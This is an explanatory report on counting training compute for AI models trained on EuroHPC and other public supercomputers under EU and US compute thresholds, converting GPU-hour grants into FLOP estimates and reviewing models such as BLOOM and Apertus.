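# Counting compute on shared public supercomputers under AI compute thresholds

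## What do compute thresholds count, and who shares public supercomputers?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that a law, or its official guidance, sets for training an AI model. If a developer uses more than that number to train a model, the law presumes something about the model's abilities or places duties on the developer. The European Union uses two thresholds, and California and New York have adopted a third, higher one.

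All of these numbers apply to individual models, whereas public supercomputing centres allocate machine time to projects. A university group or small company applies with a plan of work and, if successful, receives a fixed number of machine hours to use within some months. It may use the hours for one long training run or many short experiments, and it may lose some of them to a run that crashes. The centre knows how many hours it granted, but a regulator needs to know how many operations went into each model. Converting hours to operations requires assumptions about the chips, the software and what counts as training.

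### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a neural network takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^23, which is a one followed by 23 zeros. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s would be the speedometer reading. The two are easy to confuse because hardware makers often write "FLOPS" for the speed and lawyers often write "FLOPs" for the amount.

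Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, but counts differ in which operations they include. Most published estimates, according to the same article, cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's higher threshold uses a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which also includes other work that enhances the model, such as generating synthetic data.

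Supercomputing centres measure compute in GPU-hours and node-hours, which differ from the units used in compute thresholds. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the chips that do most AI training. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. A node-hour is one node, a server that usually holds several GPUs, reserved for one hour. An allocation is a grant of these hours to a project for a fixed period. A reserved hour may include less than an hour of calculation, because a GPU can sit idle while it waits for data.

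The European figures show how loosely these units relate to one another. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) funds supercomputers together with European states. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026), a set of slides from January, lists 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 GPU nodes across its eight operating systems. That is a little under four GPUs per node, so an hour on one of these nodes equals about four GPU-hours. The same systems also contain 15,597 nodes with ordinary processors. Since the end of 2021, EuroHPC has awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. That total mixes both kinds of node, so converting it into operations would require going back to the individual grants.

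### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but that is hard to define in law. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concedes that no precise list of capabilities and tasks is feasible. It settled on training compute because this combines in one number the model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and the amount of data it learned from. The Commission also thinks developers can estimate training compute fairly easily.

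The deeper reason is a pattern known as scaling laws. As developers raise training compute, along with parameters and data, the error in a model's predictions falls along a fairly smooth curve. The link between compute and practical abilities is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do almost no arithmetic, and that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at around 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article responds that complete success is often what matters, as in arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong.

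Compute thresholds have practical advantages too. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which no test of the finished model allows, and an outsider can in principle verify it afterwards. The article also argues that the cost of frontier training keeps small companies, universities and individual researchers below the threshold without exempting them by name. This last argument depends on the developer paying for the compute. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes access as free of charge, so a university can train at a scale it could not afford itself. The expense still limits how much compute the public body can give any one project, but the developer's own budget is no longer the constraint.

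Compute also becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve. The article cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could achieve with 10^23 operations what had earlier taken about 1.6×10^24, so models just below a fixed threshold would become much more capable. A threshold also misses risks that have little to do with scale. The article therefore favors using a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, with some mechanism for updating it. The Commission takes a similar position, calling training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

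### The thresholds and their legal effects

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is used to identify general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's criterion, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The provider of such a model (roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these obligations don't apply if the model is released as free and open source.

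The criterion is only indicative. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable, while one above it is not if it can do only one kind of thing. The Commission's examples of such narrow models include a speech transcriber and a weather model, each trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. The weather example is important for supercomputing centres because much of their work is simulating physical systems, and a climate group can train a model with that much compute without it being classed as general-purpose.

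The Commission has already raised this threshold once, because of academic models. Its preliminary approach set the threshold at 10^22, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of its reference models below 10^23 for research only. It judged these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

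The higher European figure, 10^25 FLOP, has a firmer basis because it is written into Article 51 of the Act itself. A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so is classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or attack.

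A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, even though its compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Promising good safeguards doesn't rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

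The two-week rule assumes that developers plan their compute before training starts. According to a recital to the Act, training requires an "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins and to monitor it closely after that. This fits a company that has booked a data centre for the year. But a team with six months of public machine time and a pending application for six more can only guess how much compute the second grant will provide.

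The threshold in American state law is 10^26 operations, ten times the higher European threshold. California's SB 53 uses it to define the frontier models whose developers have transparency and incident-reporting duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same threshold. The figure in Illinois's SB 315 is unconfirmed. No federal threshold is in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold anywhere, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

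| Figure | Where it stands | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines, not binding | Indicates a general-purpose AI model if the model also generates language, or images or video from text |
| 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duty to notify; systemic-risk duties |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Brings a model within the state's rules for frontier developers |

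Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations in the EU since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's power to enforce them, with fines if necessary, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A university legal office therefore has reason to treat the 10^23 threshold almost as a rule.

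The Commission can change both European figures, the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) and the other by revising its own guidelines as technology and the market develop. There is no sign that it has changed either. The EU did amend the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the amendments, mentions no change to the compute figures. But a summary could leave out such a change, so a developer near either figure should check the current text. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has also published answers to frequently asked questions. These cover the role of computing thresholds in classifying systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

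### Who gets time on a EuroHPC machine

EuroHPC owns or co-owns its supercomputers, and hosting centres in the countries where the machines stand run them. The Union's share of the machine time is proportional to its share of the funding, according to a presentation of the access rules by ENCCS (2021), the Swedish competence centre for supercomputing. EuroHPC manages 35% of the time on its petascale systems and up to 50% on the larger pre-exascale ones. (Petascale machines perform at least 10^15 operations per second; pre-exascale machines approach 10^18.) The remaining time belongs to the countries that paid the rest of the money, which distribute it under their own rules. Two public bodies can therefore grant hours on the same machine, through separate procedures, to overlapping groups of researchers.

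EuroHPC divides the Union's share of computing time between traditional supercomputing and AI, with separate AI tracks for science and industry. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (slides, June 2025) allows up to 25% of the Union's share for AI in science and up to 30% for AI in industrial innovation. EuroHPC's slides from January and March 2026 describe the same tracks without repeating the percentages, so these are best read as mid-2025 figures. If the ceilings apply evenly to every machine, the industrial track can use up to 15% of the total time on a machine where the Union holds half, and about a tenth on a petascale system.

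The science track is open to researchers, public bodies, and companies taking part in EU-funded research projects. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists foundation models and large language models among the work it supports, so the track is an obvious route for an academic group that wants to train a general-purpose model. Experts review proposals after each of several cut-off dates a year, and successful teams get access within a month. The call grants computing hours for six months. The March slides, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), give twelve months, but under what looks like an older name for the track. The 2026 overview from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, also gives six months, so that is the safer figure.

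Companies have three access routes of their own. Playground is for newcomers and small tests. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a firm submits a short application, doesn't have to compete for a place, and can get access within two working days. Fast Lane grants up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval in four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Both routes limit the applicant to a single system. Requests for more than 50,000 GPU-hours go to Large Scale, where a panel of experts chooses among the applicants and access lasts at most one year (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*).

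| Route | Intended users | Size of grant | Period | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Listed by system, in node-hours | 6 months | Peer review at fixed cut-off dates |
| Playground | Small companies, start-ups, newcomers | Small, in GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | First come, first served; 2 working days |
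| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | First come, first served; 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI models or applications | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 1 year | Expert panel; two cut-off dates a month |

Fifty thousand GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, or 500 GPUs for a little over four days. The Large Scale route is more relevant to the thresholds because its grants start at 50,000 GPU-hours. The company routes allocate GPU-hours and the science route allocates node-hours, so two teams on the same machine can hold grants whose sizes are not directly comparable.

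A team may also apply through the traditional routes, whose names don't indicate whether a project involves training a model. Regular Access and Extreme Scale Access both run for twelve months, and IT4Innovations describes the first as open to scientific and commercial projects. Benchmark Access is a smaller route for testing how well code runs on a machine, with grants of 200 to 2,500 node-hours according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). A team preparing a large training run might reasonably use Benchmark Access first and a larger route afterwards, and so use two allocations for one model. Whichever route they take, users EuroHPC JU admits must acknowledge the machine in their publications and submit a report once the allocation ends.

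Industrial users who don't qualify for free time, or who need more time, can pay for what they use, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. A company may therefore get some of its hours on a public machine without going through a public call.

The machines are growing. By March 2026 EuroHPC JU had selected 19 AI Factories, centres that combine AI computing time with expert help, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give other countries remote access to the factories. It expects the largest factories to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each, not far short of the 30,324 GPUs in all its supercomputers in operation in January. The planned AI Gigafactories, which would involve private investors, would have at least 100,000 processors each.

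### American and British programmes

The United States has no single counterpart to EuroHPC. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe three main federal programmes. Researchers apply for time on advanced computing systems through the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme offers time on the department's own machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, the world's first exascale computer. The National AI Research Resource, still a pilot when they wrote, combines government clusters with cloud credits and other donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and is open to academics, non-profits and some small businesses. A project there may therefore run partly on a public supercomputer and partly in a commercial cloud, with two sets of usage records. Britain's AI Research Resource is built around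 two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. EuroHPC also lists the United Kingdom among the countries eligible for time on the supercomputers it acquired before 2020.

Nagar and Eaves put the total capacity of the American pilot at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77×10^18 operations per second), or roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the whole pilot worked on a single model at full speed, which no real system manages, it would pass 10^23 operations in under eight hours, 10^25 in about a month, and the state laws' threshold of 10^26 in ten months. No other American researcher could use it during that time.

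## How many operations does a grant of GPU-hours buy?

The figures for the American pilot assume that every chip runs at its maximum speed. A chip training a language model typically reaches 20% to 60% of that speed. At 40%, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so a project reaches 10^23 operations after roughly 70,000 GPU-hours and 10^25 after roughly seven million. These totals apply only to that chip, at that efficiency and with 16-bit numbers, and a grant of GPU-hours does not guarantee any of these conditions.

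### The Commission's two methods

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the machine:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the processor's theoretical peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieves. If the number of processors changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. Records in GPU-hours simplify the calculation because they already combine N and L. The provider multiplies the GPU-hours by 3,600 to get GPU-seconds, then by the peak speed and the utilisation.

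One of the annex's examples, Model H, is a language model with one billion parameters whose documentation reports 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (989×10^12 operations per second) and 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6×10^23 FLOP

The annex gives 6.5×10^23, but the rounding difference doesn't matter because the model is so far above the lower threshold. Model B, an image generator, is much closer to it. Training took 200,000 hours on A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chip, which comes to 1.08×10^23 operations at a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation. At 40% utilisation the total would be 8.6×10^22, below the threshold, so the result depends on the Commission's choice of a round 50%.

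The architecture-based method ignores the machine and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains where the six comes from. The forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, bringing the total to about six.

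The annex's examples show how much the amount of data matters. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5×10^22 operations, below the threshold. Model C has 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3×10^23 operations and puts it above the threshold. The Commission counts data again each time a model trains on it, so for Model G, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, it enters about ten trillion tokens.

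The annex offers the formula only for some large, dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those active parameters. If a team freezes part of an existing model and trains the rest, each frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six.

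The formula also leaves out operations that grow with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5% of its training on very long texts, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 operations from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The annex's condition for when the omission is safe appears to be a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 8,000 tokens, that means many more than about 670 parameters, which any language model has. The scaling-laws paper that the annex cites instead requires the width of the network's layers to be much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens, which is a much stricter condition.

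### What the European grants are worth

Slides from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, give the size of each grant in late 2025. Playground grants are fixed at 5,000 GPU-hours, Fast Lane grants start at 10,000, and Large Scale grants go up to 2.4 million. The academic AI route gives 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, or 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours on nodes with four GPUs.

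The 2.4 million figure already looks out of date. *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the call on the funding website Granted, lists cut-off dates through 2026 and a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal on the GPU section of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona.

The table converts these grants to operations, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. It uses 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, as the Commission does, and Nvidia's figure of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100, which the Commission rounds to 300.

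| Grant | GPU-hours | FLOP on H100s | FLOP on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 7.1×10^21 | 2.2×10^21 |
| Fast Lane, largest | 50,000 | 7.1×10^22 | 2.2×10^22 |
| AI for Science, smallest | 80,000 | 1.1×10^23 | 3.6×10^22 |
| AI for Science, largest | 360,000 | 5.1×10^23 | 1.6×10^23 |
| Large Scale, largest in the 2025 slides | 2,400,000 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 |
| Large Scale, largest on MareNostrum 5 in the 2026 call | 4,644,864 | 6.6×10^24 | – |

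On a machine with H100-class chips, even the smallest AI for Science grant provides enough compute to take one model past 10^23 operations. On an A100 machine such as Leonardo in Italy, the same grant provides little more than a third of that amount. Two university groups with identical awards can therefore fall on different sides of the European threshold because they chose different machines.

None of the company grants in the table reaches 10^25 operations. The maximum MareNostrum grant would need a utilisation of just over 60%, the very top of the normal range. According to Granted, however, projects on that machine can use at most 339,000 GPU-hours a month. Over twelve months, the longest period permitted, that makes about 4.07 million GPU-hours and 5.8×10^24 operations. The call's worked example treats the full 4.6 million GPU-hours as a twelve-month project, although at that monthly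 rate it would take nearly fourteen months. High demand had also closed both MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI, the Finnish machine, to new allocations.

EuroHPC has made at least one larger award outside these company routes. Its project page *EuroLingua GPT* lists 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 between May 2024 and April 2025 for a multilingual European language model. With four GPUs per node, that is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or about 1.25×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. A single public grant can therefore contain enough compute to pass the systemic-risk threshold. The project also included a study of data quality, so the total should not be read as any one model's training compute.

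The traditional routes could in principle provide more compute. The National Competence Centre in HPC gives a range of 100,000 to 3 million node-hours for Extreme Scale Access. Three million node-hours on MareNostrum's GPU nodes would be 1.7×10^25 operations. But the range also covers machines with ordinary processors, so the maximum may not be available on GPUs.

### Utilisation

U is the least certain number in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed. Chips lose time waiting for data and for other calculations to finish. The next table shows how much the number of GPU-hours needed to reach each threshold varies across this range.

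| Threshold | H100, 20% | H100, 40% | H100, 60% | A100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 47,000 | 223,000 |
| 10^25 | 14 million | 7 million | 4.7 million | 22 million |
| 10^26 | 140 million | 70 million | 47 million | 223 million |

A full Fast Lane grant of 50,000 H100 GPU-hours provides fewer than 10^23 operations at 40% utilization and more than 10^23 at 57%. A team that improves its software during a project could therefore cross the threshold without using more GPU-hours.

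Standard GPU monitoring tools report "utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was running anything. A job can show 95% on that measure while achieving 35% of peak speed, and a team that put the 95% into the Commission's formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.7. The formula needs something closer to model FLOP utilisation, which a team can work out from its training speed. For a dense language model, it is six times the parameters times the tokens processed per second, divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. A model with seven billion parameters that processes 600,000 tokens a second on 64 H100s has a utilisation of about 40%.

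Hardware counters can overstate cumulative training compute because they include recomputation, which the European Commission lets providers leave out. To save memory, many teams discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds another forward pass, so the chip performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the counter's total could be a third too high.

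Sometimes a team doesn't need to know its utilisation. No job can exceed 100% of peak, so reaching 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision takes at least about 28,000 H100-hours. A 5,000-hour Playground grant is too small to reach that total on its own, however efficient the software is.

### Numerical precision

The peak speed H also depends on how many bits the software uses for each number. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second. The 989 TFLOP/s for an H100 applies to 16-bit numbers, which they describe as the current industry standard. With 8-bit numbers the peak is about twice as high. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the H100's peak rises from about three times the A100's to about six times.

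The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A team that moves from 16 to 8 bits at the same utilisation will therefore reach 10^23 operations in 35,000 H100-hours instead of 70,000. For the same number of GPU-hours, it will train on about twice as many tokens, so the higher count reflects more training. Erben and colleagues add that, for equal numbers of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. That supports equal counting at those two precisions but provides little evidence about 8 bits or fewer.

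The method is harder to apply to more exotic formats. BitNet models, for example, replace most multiplications with additions on one-bit values. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the architecture formula could drop to 0.16 for these models, a number they derive from the energy each operation uses. The Commission counts operations and makes no allowance for those that use less energy, so a provider would be unwise to use the lower factor without asking the AI Office.

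A common mistake is to copy the wrong peak from a chip's datasheet. Nvidia also lists a peak for "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips half of the values, and this figure is double the ordinary one. Few training runs use this mode. For those that do, Erben and colleagues recommend using the matching peak and counting only the operations the chip actually performs.

### Hours that don't match

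The hours may also need converting from node-hours to GPU-hours. The usual factor of four GPUs per node holds for the largest European machines. Slides from RAMSES SNO (2025), a meeting about an astrophysics code, list four per node on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. But the newer nodes on Discoverer, the EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, have eight H200 chips each, so a node-hour on them is eight GPU-hours.

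Each AMD MI250X module on LUMI contains two processors, which software lists as separate GPUs. The peak of about 383 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision is for the whole module, so applying that figure to each processor doubles the estimate.

The definition of a GPU-hour can determine which machine gives a grant winner more operations. An earlier European competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, offered winners 2 million GPU-hours on either LUMI or Leonardo to train a language model, according to the AI newsletter Data Phoenix. At 40% utilisation, 2 million hours on Leonardo's A100s give about 9×10^23 operations. On LUMI they give 1.1×10^24 if a GPU-hour means an hour on a whole module, and half that if it means an hour on one of the module's two processors.

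The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes the prize in the 2026 challenge as a year's access to up to 2.5% of capacity, rather than a number of GPU-hours. If this means 2.5% of the 30,324 GPUs that EuroHPC was operating in January 2026, it comes to 6.6 million GPU-hours, enough for 3×10^24 operations if the GPUs were all A100s and 9.5×10^24 if they were all H100s. EuroHPC JU also listed 27,104 newer Nvidia GH200 chips as coming soon. Once those count as capacity, the same 2.5% exceeds 10^25 operations even if every older GPU is an A100. A provider with a fixed share can therefore get more compute when the centre installs more machines.

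The GPU-hours a centre deducts from a grant can exceed the GPU-hours a job spends calculating, because many centres allocate whole nodes. The *CHRONOS Tier 0 Technical Guidelines 2024* from CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, give four accelerators as the minimum job size on both LUMI and the Swiss machine Alps, so a small test that needs one accelerator still ties up four.

Some charging systems also bill for things other than processors. Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing* explains that memory is the largest part of the charge on its H200 nodes, at 0.25 billing units per gigabyte. Memory is billed because a job that takes all of a node's memory prevents anyone else from using the other GPUs. A job with one GPU and its fair share of memory, 257 gigabytes, incurs about 64 units for memory. If the same job takes all of the node's memory, it incurs about 514 units, eight times as much,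 without performing any more operations. Anyone who converts a project's bill into FLOP therefore needs the GPU-hours from the job records.

### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method to estimate compute, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to get, particularly before training ends.

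With a 30% margin of error, any estimate from 7.7×10^22 to 1.43×10^23 operations is consistent with a true value at the 10^23 threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, this range is about 54,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which includes the smallest AI for Science grant. The annex doesn't specify how to treat a model whose margin spans the threshold. A cautious team would prepare for the provider's duties as soon as its estimate entered this range.

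Guessing utilisation can also push an estimate outside the margin. An estimate that assumes 40% utilisation stays within the margin only if the true figure is between 28% and 52%, and normal training runs range from 20% to 60%. The conversion tables above are therefore good enough for planning, but a team near a threshold needs to measure its own training speed.

A developer can check its estimate by comparing the two methods. Erben and colleagues find that the methods give similar results when all the information is available. They also cite earlier work in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs, where the two methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most. Because that factor comes from estimates made with missing information, it isn't a measure of the error a developer will make with its own records. If a developer's two estimates did differ by a factor of two,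 at least one would be outside the 30% margin, because no single true value is within 30% of both.

The two methods can agree without confirming each other. If a team calculates utilisation from its parameter count and training speed, it has already used the architecture formula inside the hardware formula. The number of chips and their peak speed then cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D, so the two estimates will agree even if the team has miscounted its parameters. A real check requires a utilisation figure from another source, such as hardware counters corrected for recomputation.

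Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't force companies to reveal a model's design. An academic group that publishes its parameter and token counts has little need for that confidentiality. For a dense language model, it can use the architecture method and avoid having to estimate utilisation or convert charging units. This method also gives a separate count for each model, which a grant's total hours can't provide. If the group mixes training techniques, or the short formula doesn't fit its model, it will need the hardware method or a more detailed count.

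### Would normalised units solve the problem?

Supercomputing centres have long had to compare hours on different machines, and the United States has the best-known system for doing so. Its ACCESS programme gives projects credits to exchange for time on a particular machine at that machine's rate. Its predecessors, TeraGrid and XSEDE, used service units based on how fast each machine ran Linpack, a test that solves large systems of equations. These units let a committee compare requests fairly and a researcher move an award from one machine to another.

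Linpack ratings are a poor basis for counting FLOP. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training mostly uses 16-bit ones, and chips differ in how much faster they run at 16 bits. Leonardo's rating of 249 petaFLOP/s in the RAMSES SNO slides, divided among its 13,824 GPUs, gives about 18 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s for AI training. Credits are even harder to convert, because you can't tell from the total spent which machine a project used, and the same number of credits can buy different amounts of 16-bit arithmetic on different machines.

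Europe has normalised units too. Ireland's national centre caps its largest projects at 250,000 "normalised node hours", according to ICHEC's *National Service Projects*. Such a cap helps to share out a machine, but anyone converting it into operations would first have to undo the normalisation.

The planned AI Gigafactories come closer to what a compute threshold needs. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary slide deck for bidders, measures the size of each facility in "H100 equivalents" and assigns every type of chip an index score based on verified data from its manufacturer. EuroHPC JU also plans to compare bidders' hourly prices after adjusting for chip performance. If the index followed peak speed at 16-bit precision, multiplying a project's H100-equivalent hours by 3,600, by 989×10^12 and by the utilisation would give its number of operations. But the slides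 don't give the formula, and an index meant for comparing bids may also reward memory or speed in running finished models. The index would replace only H in the Commission's formula, so the provider would still have to measure utilisation.

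## How much compute have models trained on public machines used?

Researchers have used public supercomputers to train language models well above the lower European threshold of 10^23 operations, but none of the models in the table below passed 10^25. Apertus 1.5 70B, a Swiss model, used the most compute, about 7.6×10^24 operations if the count includes the earlier version it builds on. Most of the others used between 10^23 and 10^24.

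Only the total for the first Apertus 70B comes from the developers. The other Apertus totals were calculated with the developers' counting script. The totals for the other models are rougher estimates, calculated as six times the rounded parameter count times the rounded token count, so anyone deciding a borderline case would need the exact counts from the model's documentation.

| Model | Machine and chip | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP | Basis |
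|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, A100 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 1.08 million | 3.9×10^23 | Calculated |
| Poro 34B | LUMI, MI250X | 34 billion | 1 trillion | – | 2.0×10^23 | Calculated |
| Minerva 7B | Leonardo, A100 | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | – | 1.1×10^23 | Calculated |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5, H100 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | – | 2.2×10^23 | Calculated |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, H100 | 22 billion | 4 trillion | – | 5.3×10^23 | Calculated |
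| Salamandra 7B | MareNostrum 5, H100 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | – | 6.0×10^23 | Calculated |
| TildeOpen 30B | LUMI, MI250X | 30 billion | 2 trillion | – | 3.6×10^23 | Calculated |
| Apertus 8B | Alps, GH200 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 600,000 (calculated) | 7.7×10^23 | Calculated |
| Apertus 70B | Alps, GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 million | 6.74×10^24 | Reported |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Alps, GH200 | 8 billion | 19 trillion | – | 9.8×10^23 | Calculated |
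| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps, GH200 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | – | 7.6×10^24 | Calculated |

The oldest case is BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3 that BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained on the French public machine Jean Zay. Salamandra 7B, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but took 1.5 times as many operations to train, because its developers used 35 times as much data. The training compute of Minerva 7B, an Italian model, is so close to the threshold of 10^23 operations that the Commission's 30% margin extends both above and below it.

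### How the Apertus team counted

Apertus is the best documented of these models. Researchers at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and released the first version in September 2025 along with its training code and data recipes. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put pre-training for the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74×10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 8.8×10^24, still below the threshold.

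The team wrote a short script to calculate compute rather than rely on the formula of six times parameters times tokens. The script adds up the main operations in each layer, including attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. For inputs of 4,096 tokens, it gives about 1.5×10^11 operations per token for the forward pass. Tripling that to include the backward pass and multiplying by 15 trillion tokens gives the reported total. The short formula gives 6.3×10^24, about 6.5% less, mainly because it leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the input.

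The total covers only the main pre-training run, not the earlier experiments, the later training on longer texts, or the fine-tuning that turned the model into a chatbot. The experiments would add very little. The main ones in the technical report are five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. Together they used about 8×10^21 operations, roughly 0.1% of the main run.

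### What the GPU-hours suggest

The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this an underestimate because it leaves out loading the weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s applies. Dividing the operations by the GPU-hours, and the resulting rate by this peak, gives a utilisation of about 32%. The figures for BLOOM, which was trained on older chips at a different centre, also give 32%.

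Both results are well below the 50% that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples. At 50%, 6 million GPU-hours convert to 1.07×10^25 operations, so an outsider who knew only the chips and the hours could easily conclude, wrongly, that Apertus is over the systemic-risk threshold.

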